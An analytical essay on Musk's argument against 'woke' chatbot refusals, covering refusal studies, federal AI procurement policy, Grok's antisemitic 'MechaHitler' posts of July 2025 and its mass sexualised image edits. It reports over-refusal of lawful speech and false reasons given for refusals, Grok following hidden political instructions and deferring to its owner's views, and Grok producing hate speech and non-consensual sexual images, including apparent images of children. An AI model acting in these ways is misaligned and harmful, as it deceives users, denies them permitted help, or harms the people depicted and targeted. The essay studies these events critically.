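# Grok and Elon Musk's case against "woke" AI refusals

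## Musk's argument that chatbot refusals are ideological

Grok is a chatbot made by SpaceXAI, a company that Elon Musk registered in March 2023. It traded as xAI until mid-2026 and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. People can use Grok in its own app or on Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, where the @grok account replies publicly. Since Grok's launch in November 2023, Musk has promoted it as willing to answer questions that its rivals refuse, chiefly OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. He attributes their reluctance to ideology and calls it "woke", a term that once meant alert to racial injustice and that American conservatives now use as an insult for progressive views on race, sex and speech.

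### What a refusal is and how a model comes to refuse

A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks. It may refuse openly ("I can't help with that") or evasively, for example by writing a flattering verse about a king when the user asked for a satirical one.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, and at that stage it will comply with almost any request. The developer then trains it further, on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, to comply with some requests and decline others. The model generalises from these examples rather than following a written rule for every case, and it can generalise badly, declining a harmless question because the wording resembles a harmful one. The company also places a set of standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and can change it without retraining the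 model. Separate programs called filters may also block certain inputs or outputs. Together these make up a model's safeguards.

A user can see that a model refused, but not why. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram, tested ten models for political refusals. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) warns that the reasons models give are not a reliable account of why they refused.

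Musk's complaints mostly treat refusal and political slant as the same problem. Slant is a political lean in what a model asserts when it does answer, so a chatbot can be heavily slanted and refuse nothing. Refusals also differ by what the user wanted. Few people object when a model declines a serious-harm request, such as one for help with a weapon, a crime or child abuse material. Contested speech is lawful but controversial expression, such as an argument for an unpopular political position. Over-refusal is declining a request that is both lawful and harmless.

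### Musk's statements, 2022 to 2026

Musk made this argument before he founded xAI. In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman complained on Twitter about users who coaxed the chatbot into racist and sexist replies and then took offence. Musk replied on 16 December: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*, took this as opposition to any filter on ChatGPT's replies. But Musk's post is only about training, and he equates a political lean with falsehood without giving a reason.

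Two months later a Twitter user asked ChatGPT whether someone should utter a racial slur, with nobody in earshot, to stop a bomb from killing people. ChatGPT said no, because a slur is morally unacceptable in any situation. Musk replied, "Concerning." Many people would find ChatGPT's answer absurd, but it had not refused to answer. Other users found the clearest case of uneven refusal in those months. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump, saying it could only be neutral and informative, but wrote one praising Joe Biden. At the end of that February, Musk posted a meme and the words "based A.I", using internet slang for speaking one's mind without caring who objects.

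Musk announced an alternative in an interview that Fox News aired on 17 April 2023. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), he said that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He presented his case against "woke" AI as a safety argument, saying that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. In the same interview, he called AI more dangerous than cars or rockets and supported regulating it.

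xAI's launch post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), promised that the chatbot would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and spoke of tools useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views". It also said that xAI would empower users "subject to the law" and work towards safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use, two qualifications that the later marketing tends to omit. When Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT at the time what it would not answer, the reply listed political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories and "nonsensical content". That fits Musk's argument, though a chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of them. Musk shared a screenshot of Grok answering a question about making cocaine with a list of steps, and noted that Grok drew only on what anyone could find on the web. The cocaine answer was hardly contested speech, and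 it blurred the limits set in the launch post.

When Grok reached paying X subscribers in December 2023, users found that it gave progressive answers to political questions. Musk blamed the training data, writing that the internet was overrun with woke material and that Grok would get better. His explanation is plausible but awkward for him, because if Grok could pick up a progressive slant that its maker opposed, the same slant in ChatGPT or Gemini does not prove that anyone at OpenAI or Google put it there.

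Musk was not so charitable to Google two months later, in February 2024, when Gemini's image generator drew America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. One user complained that he could not get it to draw a white man. Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and Google paused the feature, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 23 February, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, he said he was glad the episode had exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Google blamed two separate faults. Engineers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, which slanted the historical pictures. The model had also become far more cautious than they intended, which led to over-refusal, including of some "very anodyne prompts". Google had every reason to prefer an innocent explanation, but it did admit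 both faults.

The most elaborate campaign came with Grok 4.20 in early 2026. In late February, Musk wrote that "Grok 4.20 is BASED" and called it the only AI that "doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land". *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes that comparison and two others then circulating on X.

| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
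|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes | Yes, in the end | Complex |
| Is Trump racist, yes or no? | No | Gave neither | Gave neither | Not that simple |
| Was Trump right to authorise the strike on Iran, yes or no? | Yes | No | Too nuanced | Too nuanced |

Six of the nine rival answers are hedges, which are mild refusals when the user has demanded a yes or no. The other three are plain answers that Musk's side dislikes. On "stolen land", the most prominent case, two of the three rivals took a side. The comparisons are screenshots picked by people promoting Grok, so they provide little evidence of how often each model answers that way. An xAI spokesperson nonetheless told Miller that "the woke mind virus" had lobotomised every other major model. OpenAI replied that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, a figure that depends heavily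 on how OpenAI detects bias.

Musk kept using the slogan after the company was renamed SpaceXAI. When it released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, mainly as a tool for coding and office work, he still pitched it as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop*.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from these statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rival chatbots' refusals follow politics and not harm.
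2. A model that its makers train to withhold or shade the truth is a model trained to lie.
3. Lying by a powerful AI is dangerous.
4. So AI should be less restricted, and should seek the truth.

Withholding is not the same as lying, because a liar asserts something he believes to be false, meaning to deceive. A chatbot that declines to write a poem about Trump has asserted nothing about him. Doctors and lawyers also routinely withhold information without lying.

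Refusals often come with a reason, though, and the reason can be false. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a protest flyer against Turkey's President Erdogan, once on the grounds that it makes no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". It produced the flyer every time when the target was Trump or King Charles. ChatGPT's statement about neutrality in the case of the two poems has the same defect. A hedged answer can also mislead if it presents a question as evenly balanced when the evidence favors one side. So Musk has a point about false excuses and false balance, but it doesn't apply to every refusal or make a one-word answer honest. Whether America is "on stolen land" is a question of history, law and moral judgment, and answering "No" leaves out at least as much as answering "complex".

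Musk's warning about the danger of AI lying only makes sense as a concern about later uses, because a chatbot's refusal to write a poem does not endanger anyone's life. A model trained to say false things whenever the truth is unwelcome may keep doing so when it is running something important. This concern is reasonable, but it rests on an empirical claim about how training generalises, and Musk offers no evidence in his posts that teaching a model to avoid slurs makes it deceptive about anything else.

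His positive claim, that a truth-seeking AI would be safe, looks even weaker. An AI could be curious about humanity and still treat people as specimens. And accuracy makes answers to seriously harmful requests more dangerous, since a correct answer to a question about nerve agents does more damage than a wrong one.

That weakens the conclusion, because "less restricted" and "truth-seeking" are separate properties. Lifting a restriction on contested speech may let a model state an unwelcome fact or repeat a popular falsehood, as Grok did in its antisemitic posts of July 2025. Musk's defenders can point to the launch post, with its respect for the law and its promise of safeguards against catastrophe. On this reading, he wants fewer refusals of contested speech and no change on serious-harm requests. This is the most defensible version of his position, and it depends almost entirely on the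 claim that rivals' refusals are political.

### Do rivals' refusals follow politics?

A lopsided pattern of refusals can have causes other than ideology. One is caution about harm, since a person holding a flyer that mocks the King of Thailand can go to prison. Companies also fear lawsuits and bad headlines, such as those that might follow a screenshot of a chatbot praising the wrong politician. Training is also imprecise, which was Google's explanation for Gemini. Musk's side can answer that motive hardly matters, because if errors keep falling on the same people, those people get a worse service whatever the engineers intended. That is a fair point, and researchers can measure whether the errors follow this pattern.

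Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, did so for the user's politics. They wrote 2,700 short biographies of imaginary users, varying ideology, race, gender, age and education, and put each one in front of the same questions, drawn from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. The model had to give a rating on a five-point scale. Since the question stayed fixed, any difference in refusals between conservative and liberal users came from the biography. Three models showed a marked gap on the first attempt:

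| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 13.5% refused | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, older) | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

Both Llama models refused conservatives more often than liberals, as Musk would predict, and the gap is large. Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often. Claude Haiku 5.5's results are harder to interpret. It also refused liberals more often than neutral users, so declaring any political leaning seems to raise its refusal rate, with a larger increase for conservatives. Its refusals were also concentrated on abortion, where it declined 72% of the time, compared with 4.5% on Gaza.

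The pattern was weaker in other models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time, with no large difference by ideology. Five other models, from Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, refused less than 1% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had fairly even rates of outright refusal, but it often wrote an overview of the issue without giving a rating. After retries, usable ratings were still missing for 47% of conservative users and 37% of liberal ones. If evasion counts as refusal, this gap also supports Musk's argument.

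The setting is artificial, however. Few people begin a chat by stating their race, education and ideology, and asking a model to rate abortion means asking for its opinion, which a company may have decent reasons to discourage. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test Grok, and their design cannot show which stage of training produced the gaps. They also found that models lean towards the user's stated politics, so conservatives who get an answer tend to get a more conservative one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were trained to promote a single political view.

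In March 2026 the Oversight Board ran a test that varied the target of the speech but not the user. It gave ten models from six companies seven requests about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, and repeated each request five times. Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or do not enforce them. Models refused 34% of the requests for critical material about the first group and 14% about the second.

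Refusal rates varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 16% to 59%, Gemini 3 Pro from 1% to 30% and Llama 4 Maverick from 0% to 30%, while GPT-5.2 was at 23% and 24% and Grok 4 Fast refused none. For requests to state an opinion, the average refusal rate was 41% on both sides.

This is good evidence that models over-refuse contested speech, and it counts against the idea that Grok's rivals refuse only what is harmful. As far as the models could tell, the user was in Australia, where mocking Xi Jinping is legal. But the refusals don't fit the politics Musk has in mind. They protected a Gulf monarchy, two Asian kingdoms, the Chinese Communist Party and Turkey's religious conservative president, none of which American progressives would claim as their own. Caution about harm explains the pattern rather better. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% of their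 written reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments, though written reasoning is only a clue to what caused a response. Even that explanation fails for Taiwan, which has robust protections for speech and where Claude Opus 4 still refused 82.5% of the time. Perhaps the model associates Taiwan with China, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it does.

The Board acknowledges the test's limits. It used only English, two templates for critical material, and the bare models with the cloud providers' filters switched off, so it does not reproduce what users of the ChatGPT or Gemini apps would see. It cannot separate the effects of training data from those of deliberate policy. Because Trump was the only American leader named, it also does not show whether a model would treat a Democrat differently, which is the most important comparison for testing Musk's claim.

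On this evidence, some rival models refuse requests unevenly along political lines, and a few do so to the disadvantage of conservatives. Musk's critics usually concede less than that. But the evidence is far from supporting his full claim, since other leading models show little or no such unevenness and neither study found that it was intentional.

### From X into federal procurement

The argument became American policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), does not mention Musk, but it uses his vocabulary and, like him, mixes refusals with other behaviour. It gives three examples, of which only the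 second is a refusal. In the first, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. In the third, which resembles the example of the slur and the bomb, a model asserted that one should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The order applies to what federal agencies buy, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Agencies may buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that it not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that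 developers not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its output. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that fails to fix a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

Neither principle requires a model to answer anything, so a chatbot that declined every political question could plausibly satisfy both. Musk, by contrast, wants chatbots to answer "spicy questions". The neutrality rule also gives vendors wide latitude. It allows partisan judgments that the user prompts or can readily see, and a vendor may comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

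The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to get from each vendor at least an acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints about biased output. Agencies that want more can ask about system prompts, the types of output that safety filters restrict, and bias test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procurement rules, and the memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance prohibits no particular model and mainly requires vendors to hand over information.

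By October 2026 the agencies were taking different approaches to their AI contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, cut the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its standard AI clause and instead required contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant. The Pentagon kept the original wording. On 20 October it sent its buyers templates for writing both principles into contracts, and its memo described compliance as mandatory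 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

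## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Twice in the months before July 2025, X users caught Grok following political instructions that xAI then disowned. In February, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation saw in its reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the change and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. The instruction made Grok withhold an answer for a political reason, which is what Musk accuses his rivals of doing.

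At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed @grok's prompt again. Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk and Trump were both promoting. One user who asked about a pitcher's pay got a reply about farm attacks instead, though it mentioned that South African courts had called the genocide story "imagined". That month Grok also said it was sceptical that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, which xAI attributed to the same change, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. The company called the change "unauthorized" and said an employee, whom it never named, had got round its review process. It promised tighter review and constant monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that outsiders could check them.

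Musk complained that Grok was still too liberal. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" after a June response stated that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this has been true since at least 2001. On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

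### Sixteen hours on X

The clock times below are Pacific and come from xAI's statement of 12 July. NPR and Czopek supply most of the other events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI adds two published instructions: to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated" |
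| 7 July, about 11 pm | A change in the code that feeds @grok brings back old instructions |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the posts and starts to investigate |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI disables @grok on X, 16 hours after the code change |
| 8 July, later | xAI says it is deleting posts and has acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" |
| 9 July | Musk calls Grok "too compliant"; a Turkish court blocks some of its posts; xAI launches Grok 4 |
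| 12 July | xAI apologises for "horrific behavior" and publishes its explanation |

Grok's replies showed a partisan tilt before they turned antisemitic. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to *No Grok No* (Mowshowitz, 2025), Grok also named Jewish executives when a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood, and this exchange came before the worst posts.

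On 8 July Grok said a woman in a screenshot was "Cindy Steinberg", the name on a troll account that had welcomed the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok then remarked on her Jewish surname with an antisemitic catchphrase. NPR traced what appears to be the source video to 2021 and found no sign that the woman was connected to the account. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler, and it later explained the choice by approvingly describing the methods of the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

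Turkey's action was separate from the response to the antisemitic posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the court acted because of insults to President Erdogan, to the republic's founder Atatürk and to religious values, and that it blocked some 50 posts rather than the whole chatbot. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found Grok still accessible there on 14 July. Mocking Erdogan is contested speech almost anywhere else, so this part of the episode, if anything, supports Musk's complaint about censorship.

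### xAI's explanation

xAI said that the code change had added eleven old instructions to what @grok received with each post. Most were dull, such as replying in the language of the post or leaving out links. One described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI". Engineers then ran ablations, which means taking instructions out and seeing whether the bad behaviour goes away, and settled on three culprits. One had Grok "tell it like it is" without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". Another had it understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in the reply. The last was to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

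According to xAI, the three instructions worked together. The instruction to reflect a post's tone led Grok to prioritise what people had already written in the thread, including extremist material. The instruction to be engaging led it to set aside its "core values" when an unethical or controversial opinion would engage the user better. So if a user had already pushed a thread towards hate speech, Grok reinforced it instead of "responding responsibly or refusing to respond", as xAI said it should have.

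xAI maintained that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It reasoned that the fault lay in code that prepares posts for @grok, and that no other service using a Grok model had been affected. Mowshowitz, writing on 9 July, also knew of no reports of trouble in the private version of Grok. The company deleted the instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered the posts, and said the problem was gone. It did not publish results from the ablations or the replays.

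Musk gave a simpler explanation on 9 July: "Grok was too compliant to user prompts." He added that it was "too eager to please and be manipulated", and later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports. His account overlaps with xAI's, but he blames users more, while xAI's statement is mostly about its own code.

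### Doubts about the explanation

The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started one of the most widely shared exchanges itself. The Steinberg posts support him. CBS News reproduces the reply in which Grok brought up the surname, and users asked it to explain only afterwards. Mirroring doesn't explain that reply very well either. The troll's post abused dead white children, so copying its tone would have produced more abuse of them, whereas Grok attacked Jews. Many of the other posts did follow goading, and Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can carry invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok was given. But manipulation by users cannot fully explain the posts.

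Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, guessed from the published prompt on 10 July that the two instructions of 6 July were the root of the problem (Willison, 2025, *Grok 4*). Two days later he added that xAI had blamed a different set, which had never appeared in its public repository. Publishing the prompt, the remedy xAI had adopted in May, therefore had a serious defect. Outsiders could read only part of what @grok received, and that part did not include the lines that xAI says caused the problem.

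Willison also quoted another programmer, Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt, because such a tweak cannot push other models into racism and Nazism. Mowshowitz was equally confident that the published line about political incorrectness would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than a prompt. Relying on a system prompt to prevent hate speech, he said, would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He would expect a company to teach a model not to produce hate speech after its initial training, or at least to run a filter that detects it.

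They all wrote or spoke before xAI disclosed the deprecated instructions, which were much more provocative than the published ones. Bicking's point still largely holds. A model with firm refusal training should refuse a request to recommend genocide even when its instructions call for an engaging tone.

Any account of what might have changed in training is guesswork. Mowshowitz considers the possibility that xAI was fine-tuning Grok to be less "woke" and overshot. He mentions emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in others. Read (2025), in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, suggests that Grok was imitating Musk, and points out that it had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. There is some evidence to the contrary. DeepLearning.AI cites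 internal documents, seen by Business Insider, in which xAI told its data labelers to mark examples of "woke ideology" but also to avoid racism and antisemitism.

The sudden onset supports xAI's account, because retraining a model is slow and expensive. The private version of Grok behaved normally, which also supports that account, but less than it seems to. Read reports that Wyatt Walls, who probes language models as a hobby, suspected @grok was already running Grok 4 before Grok 4's launch. If he was right, the public and private versions differed in the model as well as the instructions, so comparing them proves little. I think the old instructions probably did set off the outburst, as xAI says, but that doesn't show whether the underlying model was sound.

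### The New York Times experiment

The New York Times tested how far system prompts alone could shift Grok's political answers. Its reporters used xAI's interface for programmers to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions of the public chatbot by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results.

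One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With xAI's prompt of 16 May, Grok evasively refused to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered directly but incorrectly, saying the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. A sentence or two in a prompt can therefore reverse an answer within days and at almost no cost. But the method is imprecise, since a company trying to move Grok to the right is unlikely to have wanted about a third of its answers to move left.

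The experiment is weaker evidence about the antisemitic posts, because survey questions measure political slant and come without a hostile thread for Grok to imitate. It also used only 41 questions. The more damaging result for Musk is that the version xAI sells to businesses, which lacks the public chatbot's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Much of the slant in public Grok therefore came from instructions xAI had written, some of which followed Musk's complaints. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, gives an example from the Times's reporting. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

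### What failed, and what it means for Musk's argument

If Grok's main failure was that it didn't refuse, Musk has conceded a good deal, because "too compliant" means that Grok should have refused more often. He can't easily classify these posts as serious harm, since praising Hitler is lawful in the United States. It is contested speech of a very ugly kind, and xAI moved to block it anyway. Musk could answer that refusing to praise Hitler is a matter of common decency, while refusing to praise Trump is political. Most people would agree, but he would then be judging lawful speech by its content, as his rivals do, and their disagreement would be about which lawful speech an AI should refuse to produce.

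If the instruction to offend was to blame instead, Musk may still be right that rivals refuse too much, but his company's remedy added a slant of its own. Telling a model to be unafraid of offending one political camp gives it an attitude, much as telling it to be sensitive would, rather than lifting a restriction. Mowshowitz doubts that Musk wanted anything like the result, and I see no reason to disagree, since it embarrassed him the day before a product launch.

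The explanation that Grok was imitating users suits Musk best, because it makes the episode an engineering fault rather than a political one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had also posted antisemitic messages on Twitter in 2016, within a day of its release, after users baited it. But that means the risk had been known for nine years, and a bot that copies the tone of strangers on a platform with an active neo-Nazi following needs refusals more than a private assistant does.

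I think the instructions started the episode, with the orders to offend and to blend in making each other worse, and weak refusals explain why it went as far as it did. The announcement on 8 July of a ban on hate speech "before Grok posts on X" suggests that xAI had not been filtering posts effectively before they went out. The episode shows that xAI had loosened Grok's manner without making sure it had firm limits, but not that answering contested questions leads to Nazism.

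xAI did not give up the idea, either. The revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, now if "well substantiated with empirical evidence", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. It also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format on subjective political questions. That is a sensible rule, though it sits oddly with Musk's later boasts about Grok's one-word answers.

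### Grok 4's first week

Grok 4 went on sale on the night of 9 July, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

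Nothing in the prompt mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that the model searched for Musk's views when a question called for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought this was probably unintended. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The fault was embarrassing for xAI, which had marketed Grok as independent-minded, and this kind of accident is harder to prevent than a bad instruction.

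xAI fixed another fault at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the web, found the viral jokes about the previous week, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI's cure was to have Grok distrust outside sources about its own identity.

Grok 4 also arrived without a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI had signed a commitment to transparency about risk assessments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but xAI's rivals did usually publish such reports, though sometimes late. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.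 xAI published a model card in August. An earlier card would probably not have prevented the July posts if the fault lay in @grok's code, but it might have let outsiders judge how much refusal training the new model had.

### The effect on xAI's business

The episode did xAI little visible commercial harm. On 14 July, six days after the posts, the company announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). This was less of a special favour than the headlines implied, because the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2025) made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the same day. Each had the same $200 million ceiling, which is a maximum and not a guaranteed payment. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned xAI's award in a letter in September. Her office's account of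 the letter (2025) cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months.

The General Services Administration was more hesitant. It had been close to a deal to offer Grok across the government, but left xAI out when it announced partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early August. The agency gave no definite reason. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* relays Wired's report that two employees blamed the antisemitic posts for the omission. According to Wired, the agency's leadership was still asking about Grok the week after the posts, and staff had to explain what had happened.

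xAI still got the deal in September. An agency official told FedScoop that the agency's safety team had tried to reproduce the July problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and had tested both for bias, after which the agency judged Grok 4 fit for use (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, 2025). More than 30 advocacy groups objected that buying Grok contradicted the administration's policy against ideological bias in AI. Agencies could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027, so the weeks-long delay cost xAI almost no revenue.

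## The sexualised images of winter 2025–26 and the lawsuits over them

In July 2025 Musk blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on its being "too compliant", and by the end of the year it was complying with requests that did more direct harm. In December xAI gave all X users tools for making and editing images with Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask @grok to alter it, and @grok posted the result in public. From late December, users had it undress women in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and some did the same with photographs of children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the targets included actresses and influencers but also women with no public profile. On 5 January one of the women wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about an altered picture of herself.

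### How many images Grok made

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Three groups tried to measure how many were sexualised. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran some of the images through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, had already published a smaller count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

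| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| Period | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone | People in minimal attire |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | None |
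| Children | No estimate | 101 sexualised images in the sample, so about 23,000 overall | 2% of all images showed someone who looked 18 or younger |

The two totals differ mainly because they count different things. The Times left out men and called its figure conservative. The Center included men and children, and its definition could cover a person in swimwear, so its three million must include some fairly tame pictures. Neither total counts victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or try to establish consent. Bias is an unlikely explanation for the Center's figure, even though the Center is an old adversary of Musk, because the Times used a different method and got a figure of the same order of magnitude. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech.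 A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January.

The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics' 2% looks higher, but it includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual pictures. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the Center counted sexualised images that probably showed children, and the law usually defines abuse material more narrowly. Even the low end of the range is a great many images for eleven days. According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 were still public on X on 15 January.

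All these counts exclude images made on Grok's separate app and website, where users generate them in private. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

### Musk's reactions and xAI's restrictions

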